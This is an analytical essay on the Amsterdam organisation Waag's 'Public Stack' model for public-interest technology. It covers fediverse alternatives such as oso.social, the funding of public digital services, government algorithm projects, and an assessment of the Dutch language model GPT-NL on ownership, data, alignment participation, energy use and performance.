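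The enterprise agency commissioned a follow-up. According to Waag's *Charging infrastructures and the local government*, the agency asked how municipalities could sharpen their policies in their residents' interest, and Waag suggested changes to how municipalities buy charging infrastructure. The commission is a better sign of demand than praise would be, but purchasing advice is still several steps away from a working charger.

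### Organisations join before their audiences do

The PublicSpaces coalition began in 2018 with about fifteen broadcasters, festivals and heritage institutions. Waag's *Reconquering the public domain on the internet* put their combined reach at three to five million people, but this counts the members' existing audiences, most of whom may never have used anything the coalition made. The coalition has since grown. Civitates, which funds PublicSpaces, counted more than forty members in 2026, while Waag's *Future Internet Lab* gives seventy.

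The coalition has also built practical tools. Members can share the hosting, governance and costs of PeerTube Spaces, an open-source alternative to YouTube. The Digital Powerwash scores how well an organisation's software matches public values, giving buyers a comparison that Waag's own model does not provide. But Jantien Borsboom, the coalition's director, told Civitates that when an organisation changes platforms, its audience does not automatically follow.

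Network effects keep people on platforms, even ones they dislike, because the people they want to reach are there. This affects Waag too. It runs its own server for Mastodon, an open-source alternative to Twitter, but still has accounts on big tech platforms, where it urges people to switch.

Waag's main response is Public Nodes, a research project running from January 2025 to March 2027 on the fediverse, a network of independent social media services, including Mastodon, whose users can communicate across services through an open protocol. Waag acknowledges in *Public Nodes* that adoption remains limited, and CLICKNL, which helps to fund the project, agrees that the alternatives have not had widespread success. The admission is credible because both organisations would prefer to report success. With partners including Radboud University, Waag is studying what would lead people to switch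 to these services, and plans to produce a transition strategy and a toolkit of tested business models.

Support from public institutions may not be enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, ran a pilot called EU Voice/Video. It has since closed, according to the announcement of the *Nodes on a Web (NOAW) unconference*, a March 2026 meeting on the fediverse in public institutions. The closure doesn't mean the pilot failed, but people will hesitate to move to a public space that may close when its pilot ends.

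Waag has three responses to network effects. One is to move organisations together, so that none has to switch alone. In July 2025 it brought news organisations to the official residence of Amsterdam's mayor, where they pledged to shift from big tech to public technology. Waag's *Open Socials* reports that a year later the newspapers *de Volkskrant* and *NRC* and the journalism platforms De Correspondent and Follow the Money had started initiatives to do so. Waag also co-founded European.Social, a movement that more than 150 organisations and almost 700 individuals have joined. These numbers show that institutions are willing to switch, but they are little evidence of whether readers are.

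Another reply is the Public Stack Academy, a course that Waag developed with the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and that normally takes four days. Training professionals makes sense because one person who buys software for a school can change what hundreds of pupils use. Waag describes what participants learn but not how many have taken the course or what they changed afterwards.

The third and most promising reply is to make the networks compatible. On 23 October 2026 Waag opened oso.social, a social media platform, for public testing, with a beta version due in January 2027. It uses the AT Protocol, the open standard behind Bluesky, so new users can immediately reach people on Bluesky and other compatible apps. Waag is also building bridges to the fediverse and to Matrix. Data stays on a European server, and Waag says users can move to another server without losing their identity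 or data. Compatibility weakens the network effect considerably, because people who leave one service can stay in touch with those still on it, but it doesn't help a user whose friends are all on Instagram.

### The Amsterdam plan and the problem of convenience

The new platform is also the project closest to an earlier plan for Amsterdam. In 2020, van der Waal and colleagues announced that the municipality and its partners wanted to create a new digital public space by 2025, the city's 750th anniversary. They presented it as a successor to De Digitale Stad and a testing ground for the rest of Europe. Waag was already gathering a coalition to draw up a five-year roadmap. The news organisations made their pledge at the mayor's residence in the summer of 2025, and oso.social opened for testing more than a year later. Waag's launch announcement does not connect the platform with the Amsterdam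 plan, and the platform serves people beyond the city.

Whether people stay on it will depend partly on convenience. Van der Waal and colleagues observed in their video study that people choose a tool mostly for its ease of use and features, because they hardly notice differences in privacy. Waag accepts this, and its current agenda aims for alternatives as easy to use as the existing platforms. In NPO Radio 1's *Nieuw Nederlands social platform als tegenwicht tegen big tech* ("New Dutch social platform as a counterweight to big tech"), van der Waal explains that oso.social starts with posts by news organisations, which are familiar from Twitter. It encourages readers to click through to those organisations' websites instead of holding their attention for as long as possible.

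That gives publishers a good reason to join, since the large platforms have shown less and less of publishers' work. It may give users less reason to come back, because Waag rejects the techniques that bring people back to Instagram several times a day. Claudio Cesarano of Civitates thinks better technology alone will not make people migrate. In his view, builders and funders have to rebuild communities and think about what users gain by moving.

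Moderation will also be a challenge for the platform. Its website promises a service without "toxic content", while Waag says that no single party can ban an account from the platform entirely. This rule protects artists like those at the launch party, whom Meta had removed without explanation, but it also protects people who harass others, unless the separate servers and apps agree to block them. Waag wants society to set these rules, but has not yet shown how a large group of users who disagree would do so.

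### Who pays after the pilot

In January 2021, Aral Balkan and Laura Kalbag invited van der Waal to discuss funding on their weekly broadcast, Small Technology Foundation's *Small is Beautiful #5* (2021). They had paid for their work largely by selling three family homes, after seven years of rejected grant applications. The Belgian city of Ghent had once hired them to develop a personal website for every resident. They built a prototype, but a conservative city government took office and the funding ended before the pilot could begin.

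Karl-Filip Coenegrachts, who had worked on the project for the city, concluded that public money can start such a service but cannot sustain it, because every priority eventually changes. He recommended following the energy cooperatives, which often began with government money and now support themselves with their own revenue. The comparison is encouraging but flawed, because people expect to pay for electricity but have had twenty years to get used to free social media.

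Van der Waal replied that governments should invest in digital infrastructure as they do in other infrastructure, and that organisations and citizens who value a service should also contribute. He was wary of philanthropy, which Waag sometimes accepts, because it lets wealthy donors set the priorities. The group also discussed the Dutch system for funding the arts, in which an independent board recommends who should receive public money. Such a board could protect a digital service from a minister who dislikes what people write on it, but it would not have saved the project in Ghent, where the new government cut the budget itself.

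Van der Waal said that grants for individual projects made up about 85% of Waag's turnover, and that many of its initiatives were early prototypes. Funders award such grants for new ideas, but a public space needs money every year for servers, security and moderators. Martine Delannoy, Coenegrachts's colleague, added that European funders hope each experiment will find a way to support itself, which she called extremely difficult.

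Waag's agenda offers a partial solution under the motto "spreading, not scaling". One city adapts what another has built, instead of one service growing to serve everybody. Because the software is open source, the second city saves most of the development cost, but it still has to pay people to run the service. The toolkit from the Public Nodes project is supposed to help with this. The project ends in March 2027, two months after the beta version of oso.social is due. Waag is already asking the public for donations to develop the platform.

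## The model applied to algorithms and AI

A public social network mainly has to attract users, but a public AI system also has to perform its tasks well, which is expensive. In its current agenda, Waag attributes problems with AI primarily to "the interests of owner and developer" rather than to the technology's potential. If this is right, changing the owner should solve most of them.

### How far ownership explains AI's problems

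Some problems do follow from what owners want. In *Richtlijnen voor het gebruik van generatieve AI* ("Guidelines for the use of generative AI"), a set of rules for Waag's staff, van der Waal (2026) objects that large companies trained their models on other people's work without permission and are secretive about energy use. A different owner could ask permission and publish its energy figures.

Invented answers are harder to blame on the owner. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Van der Waal tells his colleagues that all text-based systems, with no exception for public ones, sometimes present untruths as facts, in the same confident tone as correct answers. He also says that every generative system picks up bias from its training data. An owner's interests can make invented answers a worse problem. A company might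 reward confident answers because customers dislike "I don't know", and a public benefits agency might do the same because it wants shorter queues.

Public bodies also make mistakes with much simpler systems. The IT news site Computable reported that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its requirements. The risks in the other six included bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor checks on performance. Two organisations had outsourced their algorithm to a private contractor without agreeing who was responsible for what, which was the government's own failure.

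Waag could reply that governments also have interests, such as efficiency and control, and its idea of a state stack allows for this. The claim would then hold, but if every owner's interests cause problems, it no longer gives a reason to prefer one kind of owner over another.

In *Workshop*, Waag's guide to discussing government algorithms, Spierings (2021) writes that bad systems and careless builders are only one risk. A well-meant system can also repeat existing social patterns on an industrial scale, so people should judge it by its impact as well as its makers' intentions. He borrows an example from the scholar Albert Meijer. If a city has too few school places, software that steers the choices of individual pupils and parents will help only a little, whoever owns it. Ownership probably matters more after a fault appears, since it affects who can inspect the system and who has a reason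 to repair it.

### Seven projects, one stated use of the model

Waag has worked on algorithms since before it launched the Public Stack. All this work shares the model's aims, but Waag describes only one project as using the model as a method.

| Project | Period | Stated link with the Public Stack | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of government guidelines | September–December 2019 | None | Published in Dutch |
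| Five-step workshop | June 2021 | None | An early prototype |
| Algo-Lit | December 2024–November 2027 | The agenda lists it under a programme based on the six dimensions | None yet |
| Algo-Resist | January 2025–March 2027 | The same as Algo-Lit | Two preliminary insights |
| Algo-Rights | November 2025–October 2026 | None | None posted |
| Value alignment for GPT-NL | January–June 2026 | None | None found |
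| AI in municipal participation | September 2026–January 2027 | Waag uses the model to analyse the technology | None yet |

The first study began when the Dutch government was writing guidelines for its use of algorithms. Waag wanted to know whether the people who design an algorithm and those who work with it could have a meaningful conversation about it, and whether they could answer the questions in the guidelines. It chose two cases, the police's processing of online reports of internet fraud and the Work Explorer, an application of the benefits agency UWV. According to Waag's *Algorithm*, the researchers read design documents, interviewed eight teams and held a work session with other government organisations. They used the two systems to test the guidelines and did not assess the systems themselves.

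Spierings reports that civil servants inside these systems cannot see the whole either. Much transparency policy assumes that someone in the organisation understands the algorithm and only needs to explain it to the public.

Waag responded with a workshop in 2021. Participants gather around a large printed sheet and draw the system together. Spierings lists seven roles: a citizen, the manager responsible for the decisions, the system's architect, the analyst who turns law into decision rules, a software developer, someone from communications, and the official whom citizens contact first. The participants go through five steps.

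1. They discuss the law behind a decision and the harm that a wrong decision could do. At UWV, an unemployed person who got an interview without being entitled to one would hardly suffer. Someone who needed an interview and did not get one might suffer a great deal. A single error rate would hide this difference.
2. They follow a citizen through the process and ask what the algorithm does at each point. Does an official weigh its output, or, as Spierings fears, does a student worker blindly approve it?
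3. They establish which team answers for each part.
4. They look for three kinds of explanation: one for the public about why the government uses the algorithm, one for colleagues who must keep it working, and one for the person whom a decision affects.
5. They agree how to notice when the data, the technology or society has changed, including through spot checks from outside.

This is more specific about responsibility than the Public Stack, because by the end each part of the system should have someone named as responsible for it. Its weakness is that there is only one citizen among six professionals, and Spierings gives that citizen no power to stop anything.

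Two later projects help people outside the agencies. In Algo-Lit, Waag and digital inclusion specialists from the Netherlands, France and Belgium are developing ways to explain algorithmic decisions, along with a toolkit on citizens' rights. In Algo-Rights, Waag set out to build a helpdesk for algorithmic problems, modelled on the service people in Amsterdam use to report faults in public space. The first users were to be the library staff, social workers and volunteers who help residents with digital questions.

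A helpdesk is a sensible idea because it can collect reports of similar wrong decisions, which might each look like bad luck but together suggest a fault in the system. But as Waag recognises, people cannot report an algorithm they do not know about, so the helpdesk depends heavily on librarians recognising from a resident's story that one was involved.

Algo-Resist deals with civil servants who think a technology policy is wrong. Waag and researchers from Tilburg and Leiden held workshops on 11 May and 30 June 2026, where officials from different organisations compared experiences. Participants often considered criticism a normal part of their work, but were more likely to see changes to a procedure, contract or technology as resistance. How much room they had to criticise depended on their role, colleagues and relationships at work.

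The first finding is a problem for any method based on discussion. If officials feel free to object but not to change anything, the algorithm may keep running even when a workshop produces excellent objections. But there is a democratic argument for their caution, because an official who quietly rewrites a policy that elected politicians approved is also exercising unaccountable power. Waag calls the insights preliminary, and two workshops cannot show how common these attitudes are.

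Waag and two universities of applied sciences, in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, are using the Public Stack to study how municipalities bring AI into public participation. Waag gives three examples: an AI agent that plays an angry resident, software that records and analyses what people say at a meeting, and a chatbot that explains complicated laws. The team is examining the assumptions behind these tools and why municipalities see AI as the solution. It will then build prototypes that try to keep different opinions visible.

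The model's questions suit this subject. A civil servant who rehearses a difficult meeting with a simulated resident does little harm, but if the municipality then decides that it knows the objections and cancels the meeting, software has replaced the residents. Conversation analysis has a subtler problem. If two hundred people discuss a new street and most of them talk about parking, while one wheelchair user mentions a kerb she cannot cross, a summary of the main themes could easily leave out the kerb. Waag warns that average opinions get the most space, but the project runs until January 2027 and has yet to show that its prototypes do better.

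### Whose values go into GPT-NL

GPT-NL is a language model that three Dutch public-interest organisations have been building since 2023: the research organisation TNO, the education and research cooperative SURF, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. In the first half of 2026, Waag and TNO studied how the public could take part in the model's value alignment, the process of making an AI system behave in line with chosen values. They planned to review existing participatory methods and test one with civil society organisations.

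Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current alignment techniques mostly reflect the preferences of a narrow group and impose them on everyone else. That group would not be much wider if a Dutch research institute's staff chose the preferences instead of a company's staff.

Alignment mostly happens late in a model's development. In pre-training, a model learns to continue text, which does not yet make it very useful. When somebody asked the GPT-NL team's model when *The Godfather* came out, it correctly answered 1972, but then continued with 1974, 1976, 1978 and so on, according to the team's slides from March 2026. Developers next show the model examples of good answers. They can then tune it to people's preferences, for example about safety and tone, and train it further on tasks with checkable answers. The GPT-NL team did only the first of these three steps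 in 2025, with about 10,000 examples of its own.

Civil society groups could therefore influence the instructions for writing examples, or choose between rival answers in the second step. The team could also repeat this late stage as values change, because one round of training on examples took about twelve hours on 32 chips, while pre-training took months on 88. By January 2026, however, pre-training was over and the developers had already chosen the texts from which the model learned Dutch.

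Waag lists incorrect answers among the ways a model can be misaligned, and concludes that participation is crucial. Participation makes sense for bias, since people who face discrimination may spot it sooner. But a panel can't make a model give the correct date of a tax deadline by voting on it. The panel could decide how often the model should refuse to answer when its answer is uncertain, which is a choice between helpfulness and caution.

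The project was supposed to deliver recommendations and an overview of methods. It ended in June, but neither Waag nor TNO appears to have published the results. There is still no evidence that participation changed how GPT-NL behaves.

### GPT-NL in six dimensions

Waag has not published an assessment of GPT-NL against the six dimensions of its current model. The assessment below is the author's own, and Waag might judge some points differently.

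GPT-NL is weak on power and representation. Data providers and rights holders have a say in the model's future through a Content Board, and CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) notes that the national library has belonged to the board since 2024. The people who will receive letters that GPT-NL helped to write have no comparable body. In *GPT-NL*, Barbereau and Dom, who both work at TNO and declare their involvement, count the cooperation between the three developers and the voluntary supply of data as participatory design. They describe participation by institutions, in which a newspaper publisher has more formal influence than a person on benefits.

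The main assumption is that Dutch data will make a model fair to Dutch people. In 2024 Barbereau and Dom expected the data to represent Dutch society and so prevent bias. This was optimistic, because the collection includes decades of newspaper archives and many government documents, and journalists and officials do not write like everyone else. TNO (2025) later produced a report on representation bias in language models, using GPT-NL as its case, so the developers did come to take the problem seriously.

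GPT-NL differs most from commercial models in its ownership. The state contributed €13.5 million. Half of the revenue from commercial licences goes to the newspapers and other suppliers that own the data, and the other half to further development, according to another presentation by the GPT-NL team. The developers publish the source code, but TNO's *GPT-NL* states that they release the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, only under a controlled licence. They want to know who uses the model so that they can tell users when a supplier withdraws its data.

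This protects authors but makes GPT-NL less of a commons. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, made the opposite choice with its model Prelude 9B. It published the weights, training code, logs and much of the data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026). Waag favours both open technology and fair treatment of creators, and the six dimensions do not show which should take priority.

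Governance became difficult once suppliers asked how they could leave. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains that the team first planned to let them withdraw at any time, but found that it could not keep retraining the model. When a supplier leaves now, either the developers try to keep its content out of the model's answers, or it receives payment until the next version appears. The team calls the problem "Hotel California" and publishes the rules. The compromise is honest, but it shows that suppliers have less control over their data once training has begun.

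GPT-NL does well on legislation. Its developers licensed copyrighted work, removed or anonymised personal data before training, and say the model complies with European privacy, copyright and AI law. Jesse van Oort, one of the developers, acknowledges in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) that "you never get data that comes out completely clean."

Ecology is the hardest dimension to judge. TNO says that it adjusted the model's size and training with energy and water in mind, but its project page has no figures. According to the team's slides, pre-training took three passes through the data, each lasting about a month and a half on 88 H100 chips. At a maximum of about 700 watts per chip, that comes to about 200 megawatt-hours, roughly the electricity that eighty Dutch households use in a year. This rough estimate leaves out cooling, the other parts of the computers, the manufacture of the chips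 and the energy used to run the model after training.

GPT-NL would fail as a public stack, because Waag wants every layer to meet its standard and residents have very little say in GPT-NL. It still comes much closer than most commercial models. Applying the model was useful because it showed that rights holders have more influence than citizens, which is easy to miss when a project is widely described as public. However, a town that assessed GPT-NL on all six dimensions would still not know how well it performs tasks such as writing a letter.

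### Is it good enough?

GPT-NL is far behind the leading models. It has 26 billion parameters and can handle 4,096 tokens at once, or about 3,000 words, which is too few for a long policy document. According to the progress report, it summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", and the team claims in its slides an advantage over OLMo 2, an open American model. Both comparisons set a low standard for late 2026, when the best commercial models can work independently for hours on complicated tasks. Saskia Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, says that it need not match the world's best models as long as it adds value in practice.

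One early argument for GPT-NL is also somewhat weaker now. Barbereau and Dom wrote that foreign models mostly translate into Dutch and miss its subtleties. *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?* (Ledoux-Beaugrand, 2026) found that by October 2026 ChatGPT and its rivals had a good command of Dutch, although they did not always understand its cultural context.

Pilots of GPT-NL began in February 2026 with five organisations. One is testing it in Gem, a chatbot that nearly thirty municipalities use and that held almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another is comparing it with the best model now used in HIP, an assistant that helps officials write clear letters about matters such as debts and allowances. The Interior Ministry is comparing GPT-NL's answers with those of a commercial model. These tests measure the work the model is meant to do, so their results would be more informative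 than any general benchmark.

TNO planned a wider release for the second half of 2026. In November its project page still directed readers to the February report for the model's status, and listed a new test in the newsrooms of the publisher DPG Media. Even TNO's own staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default, under an internal rule of "Copilot, unless". TNO is trying out GPT-NL for the sensitive work covered by "unless".

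### The lower layers and their price

In May 2025 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), which offers another way to assess such projects. It divides AI into three core layers: compute (the chips and data centres), data and models. It calls AI public when its governance is transparent and accountable, its main components are accessible to all on fair terms, and it has a clear public purpose. The paper is not wholly independent of Waag, because Open Future, one of Waag's partners, supported it.

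They also rank projects on a "gradient of publicness" with six levels. The lowest level includes useful components shared by companies, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Public supercomputers are at level three. OLMo is at level five because it is fully open source but depends on commercial computing. Spain's Alia is at level six because its data, models and computers are public.

Unlike the Public Stack, this ranking gives a funder some idea of what to improve next. It works less well on GPT-NL, because a single scale cannot measure both public control and openness, which are separate qualities. The developers trained the model on Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, which suggests level six. But they keep the copyrighted data closed and control access to the weights, so the model is less open than OLMo, which is one level lower.

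The three layers expose a dependence that Waag's six dimensions leave vague. TNO says it has full control over the model and the data, but it trained the model on chips from Nvidia, an American company, and based the architecture on Meta's Llama 3. Waag's questions are better for finding out who is left out of decisions and what the builders assumed. A public body about to spend money needs both the layers and the questions, and should probably begin with compute, because compute determines which models it can build.

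GPT-NL, built by about 25 people, suggests that a country can afford a modest model if it already has a supercomputer. Keeping the model up to date may be harder to fund. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised the project, says in the progress report that the Netherlands often finds the starting capital for such experiments but much less often pays for the next step. A model near the frontier would cost far more than any city or small state could justify. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model of that quality to exist, and propose that public institutions coordinate many contributors instead of trying to own every layer. Their plan is more realistic than full public ownership, but governments would still have to agree on who pays.

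A municipality could instead download an open model that somebody else trained and run it on its own server, at a fraction of the cost of training a new one. Residents' data would stay on that server, and the letters might well be better. But the municipality would inherit whatever went into the training data, which is why TNO trained GPT-NL from scratch. That is a good reason to prefer GPT-NL for forensic evidence, or for an agency that must prove where its data came from, but it seems a weak reason when the task is a letter about rubbish collection.

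Waag makes a similar compromise in its own office. In his staff rules, van der Waal recommends services that take extra care to protect privacy or the environment, such as Duck AI, which anonymises what users type. He asks colleagues to use most common systems as little as possible and to avoid xAI's Grok, because he believes it serves antidemocratic purposes. Nobody at Waag has to use generative AI. The rules sort imperfect systems into three groups, which helps someone choosing a chatbot more than the Public Stack would. Van der Waal mentions neither the model nor GPT-NL.
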